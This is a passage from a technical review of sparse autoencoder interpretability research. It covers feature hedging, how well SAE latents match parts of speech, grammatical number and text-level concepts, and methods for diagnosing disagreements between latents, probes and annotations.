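A latent can also fail to match its description because the SAE is too small. *Feature Hedging* shows that when an SAE has no separate latent for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latents for related features, because this lowers reconstruction error.

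The simplest example is an SAE with a single latent and the same parent and child as before. Suppose its encoder and decoder both have the direction $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, so that $\theta = 0$ represents the parent alone. Without offsets, the expected reconstruction error is

$$E(\theta) = p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the slope of the error is $-2p_{11}$, so adding a little of the child's direction always reduces the error. The error is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. With the earlier frequencies, $\theta$ is about 13 degrees, and the error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. The latent then contains about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. *Feature Hedging* reports the same ratio for a trained SAE with these frequencies.

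Hedging can occur whenever two features are correlated, even if they are not parent and child. If the features tend to occur together, a latent for one may fire weakly when only the other is present, which lowers its precision. If they tend to occur apart, the latent learns a negative component of the other feature. Its value then drops when both occur and can fall below the threshold even though its own feature is present. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing for positively correlated features, but not for negatively correlated features or for a parent and child.

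| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Missing feature | Both features have latents | One feature has no latent |
| Effect on the parent latent | Encoder changes, decoder stays correct | Encoder and decoder change in the same way |
| Worse in | Larger SAEs | Smaller SAEs |
| Requires | A hierarchy, or something close to one | Any correlation |

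The researchers used the difference between encoder and decoder to measure hedging in real SAEs. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, continued the training, and compared the original latents with those of a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. If the original latents contained parts of missing features, the new latents should take over those parts, changing the original latents' decoder directions. Absorption would change only the encoders.

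A separate test added one latent, which fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute that mainly introduces such links, so before the change it had also partly represented style sheets.

Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. Because it occurs at every size, it is a plausible reason why latents do worse than probes, as *Feature Hedging* suggests. But the paper does not measure how much of that gap comes from hedging.

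Absorption and hedging also limit Matryoshka SAEs. Their smallest group has to reconstruct the activations with few latents, so it is prone to hedging even when the full dictionary is large. *Feature Hedging* therefore gives the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In a parent latent's encoder, absorption subtracts some of the child's direction and hedging adds some, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel out. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 for the smaller group gave an almost perfect SAE.

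In tests on Gemma 2 2B with ten SAEs per setting, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores, including probing with a few latents, over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption remained low. But a single weight can't always balance every parent and child feature, even in artificial data, so some latents will still have too much of a related feature and others too little.

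## Parts of speech and other grammatical categories

A token's part of speech can change from sentence to sentence, unlike its first letter. "Drink" is a verb in "I drink tea" and a noun in "I need a drink". A latent for verbs should fire on "drink" only in the first sentence, so it has to respond to the context as well as the word.

Grammatical categories are also harder to define. Linguists classify a word by its meaning, the endings it can take and the words that can appear next to it, and these criteria sometimes put the same word in different categories. In "the running of the race", "running" has a verb's ending but follows "the" like a noun. A latent that responds to only one criterion will match the category imperfectly. For example, a latent for words that follow "the" would fire on many nouns, but also on the adjective in "the red car". Bondielli and colleagues point out that a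 category built from several properties does not necessarily have its own latent.

### Seventeen tags in one SAE

One study tested all 17 Universal Dependencies parts of speech on Llama-3-8B, using text from the GUM treebank and an SAE with 131,072 latents for layer 30, close to the model's output. For each tag, it trained a logistic regression on the latents to separate that tag from the other 16, and measured F1 by cross-validation. Punctuation and the closed classes, such as determiners and conjunctions, which seldom gain new words, were the easiest to detect. Among the open classes, nouns and verbs scored highest.

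These classifiers can draw on thousands of latents. The one for nouns gave a non-zero weight to 10,043. To find out how few would do, Bondielli and colleagues ranked each tag's latents by their positive weights and measured the coverage of the top $k$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\text{tokens with tag } c \text{ on which at least one of the top } k \text{ latents fires}}{\text{all tokens with tag } c}$$

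The group for a tag is the smallest set of latents whose coverage reaches 95%. The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A single classifier trained on the 498 latents then predicted which of the 17 tags applied.

The table gives the size of each group, the F1 of this pooled classifier, and the group's recall on the held-out test split. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the average number of groups that fire on a token with that tag, which would ideally be one.

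| Part of speech | Latents in group | F1 of pooled classifier | Held-out recall | Groups firing per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 3.7 |
| Punctuation | 7 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Particle | 8 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| Determiner | 11 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 2.8 |
| Numeral | 12 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.9 |
| Preposition | 16 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 2.8 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 17 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 4.4 |
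| Pronoun | 20 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 4.3 |
| Symbol | 26 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 3.0 |
| Auxiliary | 28 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| Noun | 34 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Interjection | 38 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 9.9 |
| Verb | 52 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| Proper noun | 60 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 3.6 |
| Adverb | 72 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| Adjective | 81 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 3.1 |
| Other | 82 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 6.0 |

The F1 scores may be slightly too high. They cover 177,410 tokens, about 70% of the treebank, so they probably include text the classifier was trained on. They average 0.81, compared with 0.76 in cross-validation. Rare tags have the lowest scores because their precision is low. For symbols, recall was 0.96 but precision was only 0.33.

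The selected latents carry most of the information about parts of speech. In cross-validation, the pooled classifier had an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.88 for a classifier that used all the latents. Accuracy fell to 0.69 when Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of the 498 selected latents with random ones, and to 0.24 when they replaced all of them.

English has only a few coordinating conjunctions, so one latent for "and", another for "or" and a third for "but" would cover nearly all of them without representing the category at all. The order therefore doesn't show that the SAE represents conjunctions more neatly than adjectives, and Bondielli and colleagues read it mainly as a measure of how much the words in each category vary. The order also changes between layers. At layer 2, prepositions needed 71 latents and nouns 12, while at layer 30 prepositions needed 16 and nouns 34.

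### What coverage leaves out

Coverage counts hits and ignores false positives, so a latent that fired on 95% of all tokens would cover almost any tag by itself, even if its firing were unrelated to grammar.

Few latents are that active, but some come closer than the word "sparse" suggests. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, study latents that fire on 10–50% of tokens. Suppose a group consists of latents that have nothing to do with a tag, and each fires independently on 10% of tokens. Then 29 of them are enough to reach the target:

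$$1 - 0.9^{29} = 0.953.$$

If each fires on 30% of tokens, nine are enough. Seven of the 17 groups in the table have more than 29 latents. Those latents have some relation to their tags, because the ranking uses only positive weights, but a latent with a positive weight for nouns can still fire on many verbs.

Frequent latents also often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that one tends to fire where the other doesn't. Together, two such latents could fire on most tokens with any given tag. A tester still shouldn't simply delete them, because Sun and colleagues found that some track a token's position in its sentence and others its part of speech. When they removed the directions of these latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned far fewer frequent latents, which suggests that the original ones reflect something in the model.

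A coverage target can also hide a latent that matches a category well. A latent that fires on 90% of determiners and on nothing else has an F1 of 0.95, but it misses the 95% target, so determiners would count as needing at least two latents. A single latent could therefore represent determiners even though their group contains 11. In the determiner classifier, one latent had a weight of about 5.5, far above the rest, and single latents also dominated for punctuation and coordinating conjunctions. For adjectives, the largest weight was only 0.80. But a weight also depends on how large the latent's values are and on which other latents the classifier uses. Bondielli and colleagues did not report the F1 of individual latents, so we can't tell how well a description like "determiners" would fit the best one.

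To see the false firings, they calculated a second quantity for every pair of tags:

$$M_{c,c'} = \text{share of tokens with tag } c \text{ on which the group for tag } c' \text{ fires}.$$

When $c$ and $c'$ are the same, this is the group's recall. On new text it stayed near 0.95 or above for most tags, and fell furthest for "other", which had only 331 examples in the training split. When the tags differ, $M_{c,c'}$ is a rate of false firings. Bondielli and colleagues combine the two in a distinctiveness score,

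$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}},$$

which averaged 0.27. They describe a score of 1 as meaning that a group fires only on its own tag. The formula actually compares all the groups on the tokens of one tag, so a score of 1 means that no other group fires on those tokens. The noun group could fire on every verb without changing the score for nouns, although it would lower the score for verbs.

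The sum in the denominator is the number of groups that fire on an average token with tag $c$. With tags weighted by their frequency in the training split, the correct group fires on about 96% of tokens, but an average of 2.3 wrong groups also fire on each token, so the groups' overall precision is about 0.29.

False positives lower precision most for rare tags. On average, a group fires on about 15% of the tokens that belong to other tags. At that rate, the noun group would have a precision of 0.56, because nouns are 17% of tokens. The group for subordinating conjunctions, which are 1.6% of tokens, would have a precision of 0.10.

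The overlaps between groups show that the latents respond partly to a word's form and to its neighbours. The groups for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions often fire together, and words such as "after" and "since" can be either. The groups for adjectives and nouns also overlap, probably because adjectives often stand before nouns. Nearly ten groups fire on the average interjection, a category that includes words such as "like", "well" and "God", which usually have other tags.

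On the controlled sentences, such as "There is a dog", precision was even lower, averaging 0.19, while recall averaged 0.94. About five groups therefore fired on each token. One reason is that some latents fire on the first token of any text. In "I saw the cute cat", they fired on "I", but when Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of the sentence, they fired on the number instead. Such latents matter less in a treebank with longer sentences, but a tester who used only short examples could easily mistake one for a pronoun detector.

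The algorithm of Klotz and colleagues would be a better way to choose a group of latents for a tag. It adds a latent only if doing so raises the group's F1.

### Context or the usual tag of a word

A classifier could score well on parts of speech just by memorising words. Bondielli and colleagues used the random-tag control to check for this. Accuracy was 0.88 on the real tags compared with 0.54 on the random ones, and average F1 was 0.78 compared with 0.42. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

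Another of their comparisons points the other way.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, before any context | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

An embedding is the vector that represents a token before the model processes the context, so "drink" has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb. A probe on embeddings did as well as one on the SAE's latents.

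Both results can be true because the embeddings of nouns probably resemble each other, so a probe can learn the usual tag for whole groups of words at once. Random tags have no such pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The control therefore rules out pure memorisation, but it doesn't show that the latents respond to how a word is used in a particular sentence. The activations at layer 30 seem to contain some information from context, since their average F1 is 0.06 higher than that of the embeddings, but the SAE's latents show no such advantage.

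Testing only ambiguous words would be more informative. If "drink" is a verb in 70% of its occurrences, a classifier given only the word can label at most 70% of them correctly. A latent described as "verbs" passes if it fires on most of the verb uses of such words and few of the noun uses. If it fires equally often on both, it is responding to the word rather than to its part of speech.

### Evidence that the SAE is at fault

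If a grammatical category has no good latent, the SAE may have failed to isolate it, or the model may not represent it as a single unit. Researchers can test the SAE's contribution to the problem directly by changing only the SAE and keeping the model and annotations the same.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, compared SAE latents with parts of speech in an artificial language. They trained small transformers on sentences generated by a formal grammar with subject, verb and object, so they knew every token's part of speech. They then trained four types of SAE on the activations and calculated the F1 of the best single latents for each part of speech. SpaDE, a new type of SAE, had latents with a perfect F1 score. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech.

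The difference comes from the shape of the region in which a latent can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. In SpaDE, each latent has a point $W_i$ in the space of activations, and the latents compete according to their distance from the input:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \lVert x - W_i \rVert^2.$$

Sparsemax turns these numbers into non-negative values that add up to one, most of them zero. A latent can therefore fire inside a limited region, such as a cluster of verbs surrounded by other words. In a simple two-dimensional example, ReLU and JumpReLU latents never exceeded an F1 of 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, while SpaDE reached 1.

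So at least this small model had single units for parts of speech. But a linear probe, like a ReLU latent, has a flat boundary and would have difficulty isolating a surrounded cluster. Comparing the two could hide this problem, since both would score badly. The problem is unlikely to be the main one in Llama-3-8B, where a linear classifier on the activations identified 92% of tags correctly.

Grammar also includes the role a word plays in its sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, wrote 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. Their annotations pair a word with a position, so "actor as subject" and "actor as object" are different concepts, and there are 159 concepts in all. For each sentence they took one vector, either from a sentence-embedding model or from a language model's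 last layer at the full stop.

They trained TopK SAEs without labels, and supervised SAEs with one latent for each concept. They also built SAEs by calculation, from a formula that combines a vector $f_i$ for each word with a vector $r_i$ for its position:

$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

Here $h$ is the model's vector for the sentence, $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $\mathrm{vec}$ arranges the results in a single column. Zhang and McCoy fitted the word vectors, the position vectors, $W$ and $b$ to the model's activations. From these they calculated the encoder direction of a latent for each of the 159 pairs.

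They scored individual latents by AUC. Across six models, the average AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 for TopK SAEs, from 0.97 to 1.00 for supervised SAEs and from 0.95 to 1.00 for calculated ones. The models therefore contain directions that identify each pair almost perfectly, but training without labels doesn't always find them. The gap was large for ModernBERT, an embedding model (0.73 against 1.00).

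The higher TopK scores warrant some caution. Zhang and McCoy matched each latent to the concept it fitted best, then averaged over latents, so several latents for "actor as subject" would raise the average even if no latent matched another concept. For the three language models, but not the embedding models, they selected the SAE with the best AUC on labelled validation data. A latent with a high AUC can still have low precision when its concept is rare, and each occupation is the subject of only 1 sentence in 77.

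None of the 159 concepts is "subject" by itself, since every sentence has a subject. The results concern combinations of a word and a role, which the formula treats as products of two simpler parts. The results therefore don't show whether an SAE has a latent for subjects in general.

### Evidence that the model divides grammar differently

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that three models treat singular and plural very differently. Their ground truth was pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammatical number of one noun, such as "The man that the dog bites" and the same sentence with "men". They first looked for latents whose values differ between the two versions, using Cliff's delta, which equals $2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$. In most of their searches, a latent had to reach a delta of 0.7 in either direction,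 equivalent to an AUC of 0.85 for singular or plural.

They then tested whether each latent affects the verb that the model chooses. Let $B$ be the model's preference for singular verbs, measured over 367 pairs such as "is" and "are". They ran the plural sentence with one latent's value copied from the singular sentence and calculated

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{edited}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}.$$

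A strength of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model chose verbs as if the noun were singular. They did the same in the opposite direction.

In the embeddings of Pythia-70M, up to eight latents for plural nouns passed this test, and several had a recognisable theme. One responded most strongly to people and organisations, such as "women" and "companies", another to objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third to words connected with art, learning and religion. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, a single plural latent dominated. Copying the value of Llama's dominant latent moved the verb preference 88–96% of the way when the noun came directly before the verb, and 33–69% when other words came between them.

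Across the embeddings of all three models, only one latent for singular nouns passed, and only for one type of sentence. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default. If so, a probe would detect singular nouns better than a latent does. When every noun is either singular or plural, the probe can reverse the sign of its plural weights to detect singular nouns, so it does equally well on both. A tester who searched for the best "singular noun" latent would probably find a poor one and might wrongly conclude that the SAE had failed.

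The reason for the division of plurals by theme is less clear. It might reflect how Pythia represents number, but in a later layer two plural latents had nearly identical effects, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features that should have been one. The test is also weak evidence about precision, because they compared only singular and plural versions of the same sentences. Embeddings contain no context, so these latents identify plural forms such as "dogs" but can't distinguish singular "sheep" from plural "sheep".

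Latents in later layers can use context, which makes them easy to misdescribe. One Pythia latent strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers raised its value at the end of sentences such as "The man that the dog sees". Normally, however, its value depended on whether the noun inside the clause ("dog") was singular or plural, not on the main subject ("man"). Its effect on the model would have suggested the description "plural subject", and only its values on annotated sentences showed which subject it tracked.

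Some categories may also share latents. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used Universal Dependencies annotations for 23 languages to study concepts such as gender, number and tense. For each language and concept, they summed the activations over each sentence and trained a probe on the sums. They then estimated each latent's influence on the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential latents.

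Two languages shared up to about 21 of the latents in these groups of 32, a 50% overlap when measured as the number of shared latents divided by the number in either group. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. In Llama-3-8B, removing every latent shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%.

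Different grammatical values also shared latents. The average overlap was 13.9%, but for "masculine" and "singular" it was 40.6%. Many languages express gender and number in the same ending or pronoun, which could lead a model to represent them together. A latent that perfectly detected masculine singular words would still have low recall for "masculine" and for "singular". But Brinkmann and colleagues measured each latent's influence on a probe, not when each latent fires. Their results are good evidence that a small group of latents carries grammatical information across languages, but weaker evidence that the description of any one latent is correct.

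### Deciding between the explanations

A probe for nouns can score well by detecting one direction shared by all nouns or by adding up separate directions for people, animals, tools and places. In the second case, the model has no single unit for nouns, and an SAE with a latent for each kind would describe the model correctly.

Training the probe on some kinds of noun and testing it on others would help to show whether nouns share a direction or different kinds have separate ones. Bondielli and colleagues' controlled sentences group nouns into categories such as mammals, flowers and vehicles. If a probe trained without vehicle nouns recognised them as nouns just as well, a shared direction would be likely, and the lack of a noun latent would count against the SAE. If its recall on vehicle nouns fell sharply, separate directions would be more likely. The verbs and other words in the test also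 have to be new, or the probe could succeed by recognising everything that isn't a noun.

It would also help to compare several types of SAE on the same activations, as Hindupur and colleagues did for their artificial language. If all the SAEs divided plural nouns into people and objects, the division would probably come from the model. If one SAE had a single plural latent with high precision and recall, the others would have split the category unnecessarily.

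The plural-noun results from the two larger models suggest that an SAE can isolate a grammatical category when the model represents it mainly along one direction. For singular nouns, the difficulty seems to come from the category itself. The evidence on parts of speech in ordinary text doesn't yet favour either explanation, because it comes from one model and one family of SAEs and measures groups of latents chosen for their hits.

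## Topics, sentiment and other text-level concepts

The largest comparisons between SAE latents and ordinary probes use concepts that describe a whole text, such as topic, sentiment and language. Most of these studies test whether a classifier built on latents predicts the annotation better than one built on the model's activations. Which classifier predicts better doesn't determine whether a latent's description is correct.

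Suppose a latent described as "complaints about late delivery" fires on 15% of negative product reviews and on no positive ones. The description may be right, but the latent has an AUC of only 0.575 as a detector of negative reviews because it is inactive on the other 85% of them. A classifier that combines 128 latents can have an AUC of 0.99 even if all 128 descriptions are wrong, since its weights don't depend on the descriptions.

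### The comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs add anything to the methods a researcher already has. For each of their 113 datasets, they trained five kinds of classifier on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They selected the classifier with the highest validation AUC and measured its test AUC. Then they repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. The change in test AUC measures how much a researcher would gain from having SAEs.

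The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences in means. On Gemma 2 9B, with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower the average because a method may come first on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data. But this doesn't explain the whole result, since the best ordinary classifier also did better on average than the best SAE probe when the two were compared directly.

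They had expected latents to help most when good labels are scarce, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents has less room to fit noise than an ordinary probe with thousands of weights. They tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. The result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B, except on a few datasets where SAE probes did clearly better.

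Better SAEs might change this, but there is little sign of it so far. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes on the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### How the baseline's pooling changed the result

An earlier, preliminary study from Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), was more favourable to SAEs. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, it used one synthetic dataset about biological weapons, and classifiers trained on latents did slightly better than ordinary ones.

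That comparison used max pooling for both the latents and the ordinary activations. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that ordinary probes do badly with max pooling, so the baseline was weak.

A weak baseline also explains much of the change in the paper's own SAE win rate, which rose from 2.2% to 19.6% with pooled latents, then fell to 8.7% against a probe that used the whole text. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46. These changes therefore depend on only a few datasets.

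The whole-text probe helped most where the words that indicate the label could be anywhere in the text. Its AUC was 0.81 for hate speech and 0.85 for happiness in tweets, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 for the last-token probe. Many other datasets left little room for improvement, and the average AUC over the 46 datasets, calculated from the published scores, rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first presented the project in a blog post, claiming in its title that SAE probing was good for "absolutely something". They later changed the title and added a correction because better baselines removed most of the advantage. Weak baselines may also affect a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, which found that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets. Its SAE probes used all the tokens, while its baselines used only one. The study also turned each latent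 into an on/off signal, which made the results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

### What one latent can do

Results for a single latent are more relevant to checking its description, because no other latent can make up for its errors. When Kantamneni and colleagues increased the number of latents in a probe from 1 to 512, the AUC rose on almost every dataset, usually gradually. If one latent had matched the concept, the AUC would have started high and levelled off, so most of these concepts seem to be spread across many latents, at least in the SAE they used.

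Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran the same 113 tasks on two small language models, with 12,288 latents per dictionary and an L0 of about 128. They chose each latent by the difference in means. They used a single latent's value directly as the score, and fitted a logistic regression when using five latents. The table shows the average AUC.

| Method | Pythia-160M, one latent | Pythia-160M, five latents | GPT-2 Small, one latent | GPT-2 Small, five latents |
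|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| iSAE | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The last two methods aim to learn the same dictionary in every training run. ConSDL, which Choi and colleagues propose, has no encoder and calculates the best latent values for each input separately. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity between matching latents from different runs was 0.88 for ConSDL and 0.65 for Matryoshka SAEs, across several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. But ConSDL and Matryoshka SAEs both scored 0.74 with one latent, so ConSDL's more reproducible dictionary did not match the annotated concepts any better.

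These averages may understate how well a single latent can separate the texts. The selection can pick a latent that fires more on negative texts, and using that latent's value directly would rank the texts backwards, giving an AUC below 0.5. Even so, with an average near 0.74, some latents can be excellent only if many others are poor.

Results on SAEBench are similar. Its 35 tasks cover the profession described in a biography, the product category and sentiment of a review, the language of a text, the programming language of a file, and the topic of a news story. Karvonen and colleagues use 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts for each task. Single-latent scores varied little across SAE designs, sizes and sparsity levels. In the large SAE that Chanin tested repeatedly, the best latent had an average accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a single dimension of Gemma 2 2B's activations.

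The ranking of designs also depended on sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs did best in the usual range of L0, but the highest single-latent scores came from large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, which reconstruct the activations comparatively badly. These scores vary so much between reruns that small differences are weak evidence that one design is better than another.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared a trained Pythia-1B with a copy that had random weights. Ordinary probes were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so a probe can do well on many of these tasks using information already in the words. Latents from the random model did about as well as or worse than single dimensions of its activations, while latents from the trained model did much better. The trained model's latents therefore reflect something it learned, even though few match a whole topic or profession.

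### High scores and wrong descriptions

A high AUC doesn't show that a latent detects the annotated concept. Kantamneni and colleagues list 19 cases in which a single latent was the best for its dataset, with AUCs from 0.64 to 1.00. They judged that the latent's description fitted the task in four cases and was imperfect in three. In ten others, they thought the latent probably relied on an accidental pattern. They chose these examples because they were interesting, so the counts don't show how common each outcome is.

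One latent appears four times in the list. It separated each of three news categories from other news with an AUC of about 0.99, and it also separated short texts from long ones perfectly. It apparently tracked text length, although its description was about mathematical and programming notation. Someone who saw only the score for one news category would have concluded that the SAE had an almost perfect latent for that topic.

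Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether latent descriptions can help improve a classifier. On three datasets where SAE probes performed poorly on changed test texts, they gave a language model the descriptions of eight latents and asked it to rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but on the third the probe needed all eight. On one dataset, the latent ranked last performed best on the changed texts. The descriptions were therefore somewhat useful, but they did not reliably identify which latents would still work when the texts changed.

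### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They were most interested in prompts unlike those in the training data, because a monitor has to recognise new kinds of attack. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team said worked very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

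The result is strong evidence against replacing a probe with an SAE for this purpose, but weaker evidence about whether the latents' descriptions are accurate. A latent correctly described as "requests for weapons" would detect harmful intent poorly because it would miss fraud. The test would contradict the latent's description only if the description were "harmful requests".

### Known and unknown concepts

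Peng and colleagues argue that most of the negative results concern known concepts, which the researcher specifies before using the SAE. Besides the 113-dataset comparison, they cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who tested detectors for 500 concepts on synthetic texts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly, did better than the SAE. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are mainly useful for listing concepts that nobody has thought of, which the simpler methods can't easily do.

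A 2025 study by Movva and colleagues looked for concepts that predict how many readers engage with a news headline. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

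Unreliable latents are acceptable for this use because researchers can annotate the headlines for the proposed concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the description is wrong, the hypothesis will probably fail, and the researchers will have wasted some effort but not drawn a false conclusion. A claim about the model's internal workings needs more evidence. In a study of how a language model plans rhymes, which Peng and colleagues also cite, researchers found that a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the line ending in that word, then changed the model's activations to check that the unit mattered.

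Critics reply that many important concepts, such as harmful intent, are known in advance, and that a tool that does worse on them is less useful in practice. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this view but point to the many open questions in social science, medicine and model auditing. Critics also argue that simpler methods can make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues first found errors and accidental clues in two datasets by looking at latents, but then used logistic regression to find the same problems. They concede that the SAE made the work easier, because tools for inspecting latents already exist. An SAE can also separate several independent patterns, whereas an ordinary classifier combines them in one direction.

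Defenders also object to testing every concept at the same layer, because a model may represent one concept with a few directions at an early layer and another at a late one. At the wrong layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related directions, but a probe limited to a few latents can't. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer in each model where ordinary classifiers did best, which may have favoured those classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probes scored higher in later layers, so the choice of layer does matter for latents. Critics accept the objection in principle but doubt that it would change the overall result much. Choosing the layer separately for each method, using validation data, would settle the question.

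The choice of layer matters less when checking a description, because a description is a claim about one latent at its own layer. If a latent described as "negative reviews" misses most negative reviews, the description is incorrect even if another layer has a better sentiment latent.

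## Reading a disagreement between latent, probe and annotation

The F1 scores of a latent and a probe show how large the gap between them is, but not what causes it. To find the cause, the tester sorts the examples into eight groups by whether the annotation is positive, whether the probe detects the concept, and whether the latent fires. Each group has different likely causes.

As a hypothetical example, we run a latent described as "names of diseases" on 1,000 tokens of medical text, 100 of which an annotator marked as disease names.

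| Annotation | Probe | Latent | Tokens | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 70 | The description is right, or all three follow a confound | Change the concept and leave the rest of the text alone |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 | The description is too broad, the threshold is too high, or other latents carry the concept | Look for a pattern in the misses and see which other latents fire |
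| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | The probe's cut-off is too high, or its training data lacked such cases | Adjust the cut-off or add similar training examples |
| Yes | No | No | 8 | The annotation is wrong, or a linear classifier can't find the concept in the activations | Re-annotate, then try another layer or a non-linear probe |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 | The annotator missed a case, or both detectors follow a related concept | Re-annotate without seeing the detectors' answers |
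| No | Yes | No | 10 | The probe learned a related concept or a confound | See where the probe scores highest in ordinary text |
| No | No | Yes | 15 | The description is too narrow or wrong, or the latent fires weakly on unrelated tokens | Sort the firings by strength and look for a pattern |
| No | No | No | 870 | All three are right, or all three missed a case | Re-annotate a random sample |

The latent fires correctly on 72 tokens, fires wrongly on 20 and misses 28. The probe catches 90 of the positive tokens, misses 10 and wrongly flags 15 negative ones. Their scores are therefore

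$$F_1(\text{latent}) = \frac{2 \times 72}{2 \times 72 + 20 + 28} = 0.75, \qquad F_1(\text{probe}) = \frac{2 \times 90}{2 \times 90 + 15 + 10} = 0.88.$$

Most of the gap comes from the 20 positive tokens that only the probe catches.

Before reading the tokens, the tester should check that both detectors cover the same positions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect of switching off single latents with the effect that a probe predicts. The probe often predicted almost no change when switching off the latent did have an effect. In nearly all of these cases (130 of 131 in one group), the latent never fired at the final position, the only one the probe uses. Such a disagreement comes from the set-up and is not evidence against the latent's description.

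### Reading the tokens in each group

Suppose the probe catches 20 tokens that the latent misses, and 14 of them are abbreviations such as "COPD". A short rule predicts these 14 misses, so the tester can narrow the latent's description to "names of diseases, except abbreviations". The other six tokens are common names such as "asthma", each with its own latent. These six misses look like absorption, and no short rule would predict them.

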